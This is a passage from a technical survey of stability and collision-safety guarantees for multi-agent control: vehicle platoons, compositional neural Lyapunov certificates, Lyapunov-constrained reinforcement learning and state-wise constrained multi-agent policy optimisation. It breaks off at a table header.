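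Trakas and colleagues prove that, under explicit conditions on the vehicles and their starting states, no vehicles collide, every input stays within its limits, and the platoon has what they call link-wise velocity string stability. This means that each follower's speed stays within the range of speeds its predecessor has had so far (extended, if necessary, to include the follower's own initial speed), plus or minus a fixed offset that does not depend on the platoon's length. This is weaker than $|G| \le 1$ because the offsets can add up from one vehicle to the next. In their first simulation, the offset is about 1.4 m/s per link and the maximum speed is 10 m/s, so after seven links the total allowed offset is about as large as the entire speed range.

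That first simulation satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. Twenty followers of alternating mass track a leader that varies its speed, stops and restarts, and the gaps stay positive throughout. The headway parameter is 5 seconds, just above the 4.58 seconds the theorem requires. Theodosis and colleagues simulate headways of 0.6 to 1.5 seconds.

A second scenario uses a more practical headway of 1.1 seconds, with vehicles of 2,600 kg and 400 kg in alternation. The theorem would require a headway of more than 385.7 seconds, or about 7 km at the initial speed of 18 m/s. This figure is so large because the condition combines the weakest engine with the lightest vehicle, although the weak engines in this platoon are in the heavy vehicles. The paper also gives a variant that pairs each engine with its own vehicle's mass, but it still requires about 50 seconds with the same numbers. The simulated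 platoon did not collide. Its smallest gap was 0.304 m, close to the 0.3 m at which a stationary vehicle is in the middle of its funnel, so the small gap does not indicate a near-collision.

Trakas and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100 followers. The largest speed difference between the leader and any follower levelled off at about 7.2 m/s in the first scenario with 5 or more followers, and at about 21 m/s in the second with 20 or more. Vehicles at the back responded later as the platoon grew. Trakas and colleagues say that these runs do not establish that disturbances shrink along platoons of any length. The theorem does not cover the second scenario, so those results are evidence only about the tested manoeuvres.

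The last braking test compares the new controller with an older one of the same family, whose safety proof assumed unlimited force. Both controllers had the same braking limits, and the leader stopped from 18 m/s at up to 9 m/s², again with settings outside the theorem's headway condition. The new controller completed the 200-second run with a smallest gap of about 0.30 m. The older one reached the edge of its funnel, where its control law is undefined, 0.13 seconds after the leader began to brake. No vehicles had collided by then, and the smallest gap was still 20.77 m, but the braking limits had invalidated the older controller's safety proof.

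## Proving stability from local observations

The platoon proofs above cover a whole chain of vehicles, although each controller measures only its own vehicle and the one ahead. These proofs rely on equations specific to cars. A more general approach gives every agent its own Lyapunov function, bounds how much its neighbours can disturb it, and then shows that the disturbances cannot sustain one another.

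### Gains around a loop

Let $V_i(x_i)$ be zero when agent $i$ is at its target and positive elsewhere. It would be too much to ask that $V_i$ always decrease, because a neighbour may push the agent away. Input-to-state stability (ISS) allows for this by treating the neighbours' deviations as the outside disturbance. Take two agents with

$$\dot V_1 \le -V_1 + 0.5\,V_2, \qquad \dot V_2 \le -V_2 + 0.8\,V_1 .$$

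In this example, which is this reference's own, the coefficients 0.5 and 0.8 are the gains. If $V_2$ stays below some level, $V_1$ eventually settles at or below half that level, and $V_2$ then settles at or below 0.8 times the new bound on $V_1$. Each pass around the loop therefore multiplies the bound by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so repeated passes shrink it to zero. The small-gain condition requires this product to be less than one.

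The same condition appears if we try to build a Lyapunov function for the pair. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two gains and let $W = pV_1 + V_2$ for some $p > 0$. Then

$$\dot W \le -(p - b)\,V_1 - (1 - pa)\,V_2 ,$$

and both brackets are positive when $b < p < 1/a$. Such a $p$ exists exactly when $ab < 1$. Here any $p$ between 0.8 and 2 works, so the pair is asymptotically stable.

If the pair starts at $V_1 = 0.1$ and $V_2 = 1$, solving both inequalities as equalities gives an upper bound on each function. The bound on $V_1$ rises to about 0.24 after roughly one unit of time, then falls. If a safety constraint capped $V_1$ at 0.2, the bound would exceed the cap from about $t = 0.37$ to $t = 2.0$. The stability proof permits this excursion, and it occurs in some systems. For example, for two agents with $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 0.5x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + 0.8x_1$ and $V_i = |x_i|$, the bound is exact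 whenever both states start positive.

The two inequalities can still prove safety from other starting states. The set where $V_1 \le 0.2$ and $V_2 \le 0.4$ is forward invariant because the first inequality gives $\dot V_1 \le 0$ at $V_1 = 0.2$, and the second gives $\dot V_2 \le -0.24$ at $V_2 = 0.4$. But agent 1 can't tell from its own state whether $V_2$ started at or below 0.4. The stability proof doesn't need this information because it holds for every starting state.

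With three or more agents, the stability condition depends on how the neighbours' influences combine. Suppose each of three agents satisfies $\dot V_i \le -V_i + 0.6\,(V_j + V_k)$. The product of the gains is 0.36 around a loop of two agents and 0.216 around a loop of three, so every loop meets the condition that its product be below one. Yet when the three functions are equal, the right-hand side is $0.2\,V_i$ and the bound grows without limit. When influences add up, the condition has to apply to the whole matrix of gains, whose largest eigenvalue must be below one but is 1.2 in this example. Checking the loops one by one is enough when each agent's inequality depends only on the largest of its neighbours' influences. Both checks require knowing all the gains and how the agents are connected.

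### NeurISS

A stricter condition on the gains removes the need for that network-wide check. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, adapt a small-gain theorem that Tengfei Liu, David Hill and Zhong-Ping Jiang published in 2011. Their method, NeurISS, requires of every agent that

$$V_i \ge \max_{j \in \mathcal N_i} \chi_{ij}(V_j) \;\Longrightarrow\; \dot V_i \le -\alpha_i V_i ,$$

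where $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, $\alpha_i$ is a positive constant and each gain $\chi_{ij}$ is an increasing function with $\chi_{ij}(a) < a$ for every $a > 0$. If every gain is below one in this sense, so is the product around any loop, however the network is wired. Each agent can check its condition using only its own function and those of its neighbours.

The proof follows whichever agent has the largest $V_i$ at each moment. No neighbour's value is larger, and the gain reduces each neighbour's value, so the largest $V_i$ exceeds all the reduced values. The left side of the implication therefore holds, and the largest $V_i$ must fall. Ties between agents take some extra work. In the two-agent example, $V_2$ is always the larger, and it falls from 1 to 0.48 while $V_1$ rises to 0.24.

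Because the maximum never rises, no agent's $V_i$ can exceed the largest starting value in the network. This is a kind of safety guarantee, but the agent that starts furthest from its target sets the bound for every agent. An agent gets no tighter bound even if it and its neighbours all start close to their targets.

Some stable pairs meet the requirement that every gain be below one only after their functions are rescaled. For example, gains of 2 and 0.3 have a product of 0.6, but the first gain is too large. Multiplying $V_2$ by 2.5 changes the gains to 0.8 and 0.75, which both meet the requirement. Choosing this factor requires knowing both gains. The local condition therefore assumes that all agents measure their deviations on a common scale, which NeurISS finds by training the agents' functions together.

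For each agent, NeurISS learns a controller, the function $V_i$ and a gain, which is a multiplier that a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. $V_i$ can't be negative because it is the sum of a quadratic term, the squares of one neural network's outputs and the non-negative output of another. Training requires the equations of motion. An "if–then" condition has no useful gradient, so the training loss replaces it with two penalties. One is positive when $V_i$ exceeds the neighbours' values after the gain has reduced them, and the other is positive when $V_i$ doesn't decrease fast enough. The condition holds if either penalty is zero, but training minimises a weighted sum of both. Further terms in the loss pull $V_i$ to zero at the goal and keep the controller close to a conventional one.

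Each controller acts only on the state of its own subsystem, but that state can include measurements of its neighbours. In the platoon test, a truck's state consists of its own speed and its distances to the trucks ahead and behind.

Since each condition involves only one neighbourhood, certificates can carry over to larger networks. Every agent in the new network needs a counterpart in the old one with the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours, and an agent shared by overlapping neighbourhoods must have the same function in each. For example, if five trucks are trained so that the middle three share one controller and one $V_i$, a longer platoon of any length can use the first truck's functions at the front, the fifth truck's at the back and the shared ones in between. If some parameters are uncertain but the dynamics are affine in the parameters and in the control input,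 it is enough to check the condition at the parameters' extreme values, such as the lowest and highest speeds of the leading truck.

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues trained on small networks of microgrids, voltage regulators, trucks and drones, then applied the truck and drone controllers to 100 agents without retraining. The table compares the average reward of NeurISS with that of the best alternative in each test. (Higher is better, and rewards are not comparable between rows.)

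| Test | NeurISS | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 microgrids | 2,027 | 2,235 (reinforcement learning with a Lyapunov critic) |
| Voltage at 8 grid nodes | 2,484 | 2,252 (conventional droop control) |
| 5 trucks | 2,055 | 1,979 (centralised neural Lyapunov controller) |
| 4 drones | 1,714 | 1,549 (multi-agent reinforcement learning) |
| 100 trucks | 1,920 | 1,817 (multi-agent reinforcement learning) |
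| 100 drones | 44,723 | 44,184 (linear-quadratic regulator) |

For 100 drones, multi-agent reinforcement learning earned a reward of only 26,594. The paper reports that NeurISS had up to 75% lower tracking errors than reinforcement learning in large networks. The linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller that NeurISS uses as its starting point, came within about 1% of NeurISS in reward. Training a centralised controller for the same 100 drones would have taken roughly 250 hours.

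These tests do not measure the property in the theorem, which is convergence to a fixed goal set. In the truck and drone tests, the target keeps accelerating and braking, so the tracking error cannot converge to zero under any of the controllers.

The goal sets cause a further problem. For the trucks, the goal set contains every state with equal distances ahead and behind, whatever the speeds. Evenly spaced trucks with unequal speeds are therefore in the goal set but can leave it immediately, since no controller can change a speed instantly. If the functions satisfied the theorem's conditions, the trucks would have to stay in the set, because the largest $V_i$ would be zero and could not rise. So no exact certificate exists for this goal set, however long the training. The drones' goal set also leaves their velocities free. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues call the learned functions only candidates,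 because they trained them on finitely many samples and did not verify them.

### Bounds that do not grow with the network

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing verification and aims for string stability, a stronger property. Unlike ordinary stability, string stability prevents a disturbance from growing as it travels down a platoon. The paper's version, scalable input-to-state stability, requires the largest deviation of any agent to be bounded by a decaying term plus a term for the disturbances, neither of which may depend on the number of agents.

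Their certificate works in discrete time. At step $k$, agent $i$ must satisfy

$$V_i(x_{i,k+1}) \le \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i \cup \{i\}} \gamma_{ij} V_j(x_{j,k}) + \psi\,|d_{i,k}|, \qquad \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i \cup \{i\}} \gamma_{ij} \le 1 - \varepsilon ,$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the disturbance, $\psi$ its gain, and $\varepsilon$ a number between 0 and 1. The influences here add up, and limiting each agent's total gain excludes cases like the three agents with gains of 0.6. Let $V^{\max}_k$ be the largest $V_i$ at step $k$ and $\bar d$ the largest disturbance. Then $V^{\max}_{k+1} \le (1-\varepsilon)V^{\max}_k + \psi \bar d$, and repeating this step gives

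$$V^{\max}_k \le (1-\varepsilon)^k\, V^{\max}_0 + \frac{\psi \bar d}{\varepsilon} .$$

The bound does not depend on the number of agents, but it can still be large. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last term is $100\,\psi\bar d$, which may be more than the gap between two vehicles allows.

In a chain where each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, the condition also limits how disturbances pass from one vehicle to the next. If a follower starts at equilibrium and has no disturbance of its own, the peak of its $V_i$ is at most $\gamma_{i,i-1}/(1-\gamma_{ii})$ times its predecessor's, and this ratio is below one. This does not prove that oscillations in speed alone shrink, because $V_i$ depends on both spacing and speed.

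Each controller uses its neighbours' states as well as its own, which is more information than a NeurISS controller uses. Reinforcement learning or imitation of a known controller produces the initial policies, and further training adjusts them together with the functions $V_i$ and the gains. The method doesn't require the exact equations of motion, because another neural network learns them from data. A verifier, a program that proves inequalities about neural networks over a whole region, then searches for states that violate an agent's condition. If it finds any, training resumes with 20 noisy copies of each added to the data. The platoon needed two rounds of this, the drones three and the microgrids six.

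To cover errors in the learned dynamics, Zhou and colleagues subtract a margin $\delta_i > 0$ from the right-hand side of the first inequality. This stricter condition can't hold at the equilibrium, because the right-hand side is $-\delta_i$ when all states and disturbances are zero, and $V_i$ is never negative. A check would have to leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium or drop the margin, and either change weakens the conclusion. Without a margin or disturbances, if model error can raise $V_i$ by at most $\eta$ per step, the recursion brings $V^{\max}$ down to about $\eta/\varepsilon$, but not necessarily to zero.

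The verifier also covers only a bounded operating region, and the theorem assumes that the agents stay inside it. One way to guarantee this is to find a level $c$ such that every set $\{V_i \le c\}$ lies inside the region and $\psi\bar d \le \varepsilon c$. Then if every $V_i$ starts at or below $c$, they all stay there. This is a forward invariance argument, so the stability proof depends on a small safety proof.

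Zhou and colleagues reuse certificates to reduce the verification needed. One theorem lets agents in equivalent positions share a certificate, so in a star-shaped network with identical outer agents, only the hub and one outer agent need checking. A second theorem shows that when new agents are added, only they need checking if the existing agents don't react to them, as in a chain where each vehicle follows the one ahead. A third transfers certificates between networks with matching parts. As stated, it matches every agent in the new network to a different agent in the old one, so it can't by itself certify a larger network. The corresponding result for NeurISS matches one neighbourhood at a time and can certify larger networks.

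Reuse saved computing time, especially for large systems. For a platoon of 10 vehicles, training and verifying everything took about 1,770 seconds, compared with 1,110 with reuse. For 50 vehicles, the full procedure did not finish within four hours, while the version with reuse again took about 1,110 seconds. The full procedure also timed out for 20 drones and for 50 microgrids, which took about 1,210 and 1,050 seconds with reuse. When Zhou and colleagues added five vehicles to a verified platoon of five, reuse cut verification from 236 to 61 seconds, but total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because most of that time was spent on training.

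They also tested string stability directly, in a platoon that mixed automated and human-driven vehicles. They measured the largest ratio of one vehicle's speed oscillations to those of the vehicle ahead. For a disturbance with a period of 15 seconds and an amplitude of 4 m/s, the ratio was 1.001 with the original learned policy, 0.995 with the compositional ISS method of Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, and 0.993 with the new method. At an amplitude of 7 m/s, the ratios were 4.61, 1.12 and 0.993. The compositional method was designed for stability, so its 12% amplification doesn't contradict its theorem. The reported figures cover two amplitudes at one frequency. They add a direct measurement of speed, which the certificate doesn't bound separately.

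### Lyapunov constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually works without equations of motion, and a policy that earns a high reward may not stabilise the system. *Lyapunov-Based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Control* (Zhang, Dong and Pan, 2020) was an early attempt to add a stability condition when many agents learn together. It uses centralised training with decentralised execution. The critic takes the joint state as input, while each agent's policy uses that agent's observations, such as its own state and those of its neighbours.

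Their theorem improves on a policy that is already stable. Suppose the old policy has a Lyapunov function $L$ of the joint state $s$, and that in state $s_t$ its joint action $a^{\text{old}}$ leads to $s_{t+1}$. A new policy with joint action $a^{\text{new}}$ is also stable if

$$L(s_{t+1}) + l_L\, l_f\, \|a^{\text{new}} - a^{\text{old}}\| - L(s_t) \le 0$$

at every state. The Lipschitz constant $l_f$ limits how far a change of action can move the next state, and $l_L$ limits how much that shift can change $L$. Their product times the change of action is therefore the most that the new policy can add to $L$. If the old action lowers $L$ by 0.3 in some state and $l_L l_f = 2$, the new action may differ from it by at most 0.15. The appeal of the inequality is that old data suffice to judge a new policy. Because it allows $L$ to stay constant, it proves stability but not convergence.

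The theorem requires the inequality to hold at every state, but as Zhang, Dong and Pan note, no learner can visit infinitely many states. Their algorithm adds the left-hand side of the inequality, together with a cost term, to the training objective as a penalty averaged over samples. A rise in $L$ at one state can then be offset by a larger fall at another, or by a better reward. The algorithm also starts from randomly initialised networks, whereas the theorem assumes a stable policy with a known $L$. The paper claims a stability guarantee, but the guarantee applies to policies that meet the theorem's conditions, and nothing shows that the trained policies do.

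The experiment was a rendezvous task in which simulated wheeled robots started at different places and had to meet at a target whose location only some of them, the leaders, knew. Each robot controlled its forward and angular acceleration. Zhang, Dong and Pan trained policies with and without the Lyapunov penalty and ran 500 evaluation episodes from random starting positions, counting an episode as a success if all the robots ended at the target. They report that the penalty raised the success rate dramatically, although both versions had converged in training. This is evidence that the penalty helps agents reach a target, but a finite number of short runs can't establish stability.

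The paper also did not report any measure of collisions. Point-like agents may have no collisions to measure, but robots with physical size would collide at the end of every successful episode because they would all be heading for a single meeting point. Zhang, Dong and Pan motivate their work by the "abnormal or dangerous behaviors" that unstable policies may produce, but a stable policy would be dangerous for such robots in this task.

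Yao, Han and Yin (2024), in *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*, also train without the joint state. Each subsystem has its own critic, which estimates future cost from local states and actions only. This estimate serves as a local Lyapunov function $L^i$. Each controller computes a number $m^i$, the change in its $L^i$ over a step plus a multiple of its current cost. It sends this number to the other controllers and receives the sum of theirs. Training pushes the total towards zero or below on average. The controllers exchange nothing after training.

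This approach needs no gains between pairs of subsystems, because it looks only at the sum $L = \sum_i L^i$. One subsystem may get worse as long as the others improve enough. The property it aims for is also weaker than asymptotic stability from every start. A system is stable in mean cost if the expected squared distance from the reference goes to zero, where the expectation covers random starts and random events. The theorem assumes that the closed loop is ergodic, meaning that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started, and requires

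$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(s_{k+1}) - L(s_k)] \le -\alpha_3\, \mathbb{E}\,[C(s_k)] ,$$

where $C$ is the squared distance, $\alpha_3 > 0$, and states follow their long-run distribution.

This condition can hold only if the expected cost is already zero, which is the conclusion of the theorem. In the long-run distribution, the expected value of $L$ is the same from one step to the next, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero. With persistent random disturbances, the expected cost stays positive and the condition fails. Unlike the long-run distribution, the training data include the early part of each run, when the system is still approaching the reference and $L$ falls. A decrease in those data shows that the controllers make progress on average from the sampled starts.

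Yao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical plant with two reactors and a separator. Each of the three controllers set the heating of one vessel and observed that vessel's temperature and two concentrations. From 100 random starts, the plant approached the reference within about an hour of simulated time and stayed close to it. With disturbances 100 times as large, the trajectories were noisier, but their average still generally approached the reference. The learned controllers settled sooner than a model predictive controller that used the plant's equations, with moderate overshoot, particularly in the temperatures. If a reactor had a maximum safe temperature, the overshoot could exceed it, because stability in mean cost does not limit overshoot.

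### What still needs global knowledge

A controller can act on local observations alone even if its stability proof requires non-local information. The table lists what each controller observes in operation separately from what its training and proof use.

| Method | Observed in operation | Used in training | Needed for the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xiu and colleagues | State of own subsystem | Equations and sampled states of neighbouring subsystems | A valid condition for every agent, with all $V_i$ on one scale |
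| Zhou and colleagues | Own and neighbours' states | Learned dynamics and gains for every link | The same, with a common $\varepsilon$ and $\psi$, and the network structure if certificates are reused |
| Zhang, Dong and Pan | Own and neighbours' states | Joint state and all actions | A decrease of $L$ at every joint state |
| Yao and colleagues | State of own subsystem | Local data and the sum of the others' numbers | The average change in total $L$ over the long-run joint distribution |

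The first two methods come closest to a local proof, because each agent can check its inequality without the joint state, but stability follows only if every agent passes. If one truck's certificate is wrong, its $V_i$ may grow, and its neighbours' values may grow too, because their bounds depend on $V_i$. A truck's own check, even when correct, therefore doesn't establish that the platoon is stable.

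Both methods also assume that each agent's neighbours stay the same. This is reasonable for a power grid or a platoon in fixed order, but drones that fly past each other keep gaining and losing neighbours. The argument about the largest $V_i$ can still hold when neighbours change if each agent keeps the same $V_i$ and its condition holds for every set of neighbours it might have. The number of cases to check then grows with the number of agents that can come within range.

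## Proving state-wise safety from the joint state

In the stability proofs above, each agent has its own function $V_i(x_i)$, which measures how far that agent is from its target. A collision constraint, however, has to depend on the states of at least two agents, because one drone's position and velocity aren't enough to determine whether it overlaps another drone.

A designer can avoid reasoning about the joint state by giving each agent its own region, for example by making drones fly at different heights. Each agent then stays safe by staying in its region, whatever the others do. But agents that share a junction, corridor or landing pad have no such regions, so their safe set is a set of joint states.

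### The barrier condition for a pair

For two disc-shaped robots, take the barrier from the first section, $h_{ij} = \|p_i - p_j\| - (2r + \rho)$. Suppose that each robot controls its velocity directly, so $\dot p_i = u_i$, and let $n_{ij}$ be the unit vector that points from robot $j$ to robot $i$. The gap changes at the rate $n_{ij}^\top(u_i - u_j)$, so the barrier condition is

$$n_{ij}^\top (u_i - u_j) \ge -\alpha h_{ij} .$$

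The condition depends on both robots' positions and inputs. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a safety margin of 1 m, the robots may approach each other at a combined speed of at most 1 m/s. A robot that approaches at 0.8 m/s satisfies the condition if the other stands still and violates it if the other approaches at 0.5 m/s.

The robots therefore need some way to divide the avoidance. For a single agent, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a quadratic program that finds the closest action to the learned policy's choice that still satisfies the barrier condition. The same idea works for a team if one program chooses all the inputs together:

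$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_N} \ \sum_i \|u_i - \pi_i(o_i)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_{ij}^\top (u_i - u_j) \ge -\alpha h_{ij} \ \text{ for every pair } i, j .$$

The solution divides the required slowdown between the robots. If two robots have 1 m to spare between them and would each approach at 1 m/s, their closing speed of 2 m/s exceeds the limit by 1 m/s, so each slows by 0.5 m/s.

With three robots, the shares are harder to guess. Suppose A, B and C are in a line from left to right. Their controllers command A to move right at 2 m/s and B and C to stand still. A has 1 m to spare behind B, and B has 0.2 m to spare behind C. Without C, A and B would move at 1.5 and 0.5 m/s, but B would then approach C too fast. The joint program makes A move at 1.4 m/s, B at 0.4 m/s and C at 0.2 m/s. C has to move because of A, even though B may block C's sensors from detecting A.

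If the robots carry out the program's solution at every moment, every pair satisfies its condition, so the set where all the $h_{ij}$ are non-negative is forward invariant. Inside this set the program always has a solution, because stopping all the robots satisfies every condition. The computer that solves the program needs the positions and intended velocities of the whole team, and with 100 robots it has to handle 4,950 pairwise conditions.

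Robots that control their acceleration can't stop at once. The gap alone then makes a poor barrier, because its rate of change depends on the velocities, which no input can change instantly. The barrier has to include the braking distance. For two agents that approach head-on along a track, with speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, a gap $d$ and brakes that deliver at most $b$, a suitable function is

$$h = d - \frac{v_1^2 + v_2^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -(v_1 + v_2) - \frac{v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2}{b},$$

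where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accelerations. Under full braking $a_1 = a_2 = -b$, so $\dot h = 0$. Whenever $h \ge 0$, full braking therefore satisfies the barrier condition. If $h$ is negative, the agents will collide however hard they brake.

### What a safety constraint can require

A barrier proof of this kind rules out every violation from every start in the safe set, but it requires the equations of motion, which are often unavailable in reinforcement learning. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, say that no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. A learner without this knowledge may have to try an action to find out that it is unsafe. Many learning methods use a weaker safety requirement, and the differences between requirements are easy to miss because papers describe them all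 in similar words.

Let $c_t$ be 1 at each step in which two robots overlap and 0 otherwise. Adapted from Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a constraint can limit the expected total cost, limit the expected cost at each step, or forbid violations altogether:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \xi \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \mathbb{P}(c_t = 0) = 1 \ \text{ for every } t .$$

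A budget of $\xi = 0.1$ for the expected number of unsafe steps per episode allows a collision in at most one episode out of ten, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues discuss this inequality.

A limit on the expected cost at each step can allow more collisions, even though it looks stricter. If every episode has one collision, at a random step out of 500, the expected cost at each step is only 0.002. The table compares three policies and also lists the expected value of the worst cost in an episode, which some newer methods limit instead.

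| Overlaps in episodes of 500 steps | Expected total | Highest expected cost at any step | Expected worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, at a random time, in 1 episode out of 10 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| One step, at a random time, in every episode | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| The last 100 steps, in 1 episode out of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

All three policies violate the hard requirement. They would all satisfy a limit of 0.01 on the expected cost at each step, even the one that collides in every episode. A policy that collides in one of every ten episodes and one that collides in one of every thousand would both satisfy a limit of 0.1 on the expected total cost.

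Many methods also discount later costs, multiplying a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts as 0.049. A policy that collides at step 300 of every episode would then meet a budget of 0.1.

If the budget is exactly zero and costs are never negative, the differences disappear, because an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if all of them are zero, apart from events of probability zero. But training can only estimate this average from a finite number of episodes, and an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the true average is zero.

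Formulations with the same name can contain different requirements. Two papers published in the same year, with the same lead author, both define a "state-wise constrained Markov decision process". Zhao, He and colleagues require the cost of every transition on a trajectory to stay below a limit, while Zhao, Chen and colleagues apply the limit to the expected cost.

### Training a team against an expected total

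*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) applies the limit on expected total cost to teams. In its method, MACPO, each agent has its own cost functions, and the expected discounted total of each must stay within a budget. An agent's cost depends on the joint state and its own action, so other agents can raise its later costs by changing the state. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other.

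The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each takes account of the updates before its own. What keeps the costs under control is that the updates are small. For a cost of agent $i$ with expected total $J_i$, the paper proves that

$$J_i(\text{new}) \le J_i(\text{old}) + L_i + \nu_i \sum_k D_k, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

$L_i$ is the change in cost predicted from the old policy's data, and $D_k$ measures how far agent $k$'s policy has moved at the state where it moved the most. The advantage $A_i$ is the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average. If each agent keeps the right-hand side within its budget, the new joint policy is within the budget too.

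The bound is very conservative. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\nu_i$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage. If that advantage is 1, the $D_k$ must sum to less than about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to keep the last term below 0.01.

For the exact algorithm, Gu and colleagues prove that every policy in the training sequence meets its budgets and that the expected reward never falls. The theorem as stated includes the initial policy, so it doesn't apply to a run that starts from an unsafe one. Both the cost value functions and the policies take the full state as input, so the theorem covers agents with global information. It guarantees safety only on average over episodes.

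The practical version replaces the largest policy change with an average over sampled states and uses linear approximations of the costs. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an update may then exceed a cost limit, in which case the next update only reduces the cost. They tested the method on simulated walking robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents, and on two robot arms inserting a peg into a hole. Over five random seeds, the measured costs fell to zero or nearly zero, even though training began with unsafe policies. Three methods without constraints kept exceeding the limits. Neither MACPO nor its simpler companion method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, one of the unconstrained methods.

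### Limiting the worst moment

An episode's total cost can be low even if one step is a serious violation. SCPO, a single-agent method by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, instead limits the expected maximum cost of any step in an episode. Standard reinforcement learning works with sums, so SCPO turns the maximum into a sum by including the highest cost so far in the state and counting only increases in it. If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 0.5.

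With this change, an argument like the one for MACPO shows that an exact update keeps the expected worst cost within its limit. The bound includes a safety margin of $2(H+1)\,\epsilon\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $H$ is the episode length, $\delta$ the permitted size of the update and $\epsilon$ the largest average cost advantage at any state. For $H = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the margin is about $200\,\epsilon$. The experiments set the limit to zero, which leaves almost no room for such a margin. The practical algorithm uses sample estimates. If the limit is already exceeded and no update passes the test, it accepts one that merely lowers the expected cost.

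SCPO's cost critic takes as input the state of one robot and the highest cost so far, so the method by itself gives no guarantee about a team. The test robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In most tasks, the measured cost after training was close to zero and lower than with the alternatives. On a simulated humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step of any method but a higher cost per episode than several, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute to the humanoid taking longer and more careful routes. They say that their theory holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible in deployment.

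*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hard requirement, again for one agent. Many constrained methods add the cost to the training objective with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the policy exceeds its budget and falls when it doesn't. Using one weight for all states tends to make the policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough near hazards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead train a neural network $\lambda(x)$ that gives each state its own weight.

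They write the constraint as $F^\pi(x) \le 0$, where $F^\pi(x)$ is the discounted number of future violations under policy $\pi$ from state $x$. This number is zero exactly when no violation ever follows. Earlier multiplier networks tended to oscillate, because the weights lag behind the policy, and a correction at one state spills over to its neighbours. The new method fits the network to the target

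$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\{\lambda(x) + \rho F^\pi(x),\, 0\},$$

and adds a quadratic penalty of strength $\rho$ that responds to violations at once.

Two theorems show that the weights converge and that any limiting policy is safe and optimal. They assume that the networks can represent every function exactly, that the reward is concave in the policy and that $F^\pi$ is convex in it. Nothing ensures that these assumptions hold for neural-network policies. The experiments also relax the constraint to $F^\pi(x) \le d$, with $d = 0.1$ by default, to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. With the experiments' discount of 0.99, a policy can meet this constraint at the starting states and still be certain to violate safety at step 230 or later. Training also penalises states along the trajectory, so the learned policies may do better.

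Zhang, Yang and colleagues report the best overall balance of reward and cost across eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, with smaller oscillations than the earlier multiplier network. In their maps of $\lambda(x)$, the weights around an obstacle rise as a robot speeds up, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The corresponding network for a team would need the joint state as input, because the danger also depends on how fast the other agents approach.

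### Dividing a joint violation among the agents

When several robots carry one package into an obstacle, the shared cost doesn't show which robot should have acted differently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) combines SCPO's running maximum with a rule for dividing each cost among the robots. The constraint is a function of the joint state, such as the clearance between the package and the nearest obstacle, and training limits the expected peak violation in an episode.

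Whenever the peak rises by $\Delta c_t$, the method calculates how strongly each agent's action at that step influenced the smallest clearance of the whole episode. It does so by differentiating through a simulator of the motion. If the influences $z_i$ of three agents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the peak rises by 0.02, then agent $i$ pays

$$\tilde c_i = N\,\Delta c_t\, \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j},$$

or 0.036, 0.018 and 0.006. The average is again 0.02, so the division preserves the team's cost. It uses only the size of an influence, not its direction. Zheng and colleagues add that preserving the total doesn't make the resulting policy updates an unbiased estimate of those for the shared cost.

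Two critics take the joint state as input, one for the reward and one for the team's cost. A third critic estimates a single agent's share of that cost from the agent's local observation, and the policy update uses this estimate. The joint cost critic affects the policy only through a penalty that keeps the average of the local estimates close to the joint estimate. Both cost critics also receive the highest violation so far, but the deployed policies do not.

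The equations prove that the shares add up correctly, but they don't bound the violations of a trained policy, so the evidence for safety is experimental. In the transport task, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles to a goal. A violation occurs when the package comes within 2 cm of an obstacle. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of episodes without a violation, and the second is the percentage that also reached the goal. MAPPO is a common multi-agent method without constraints.

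| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
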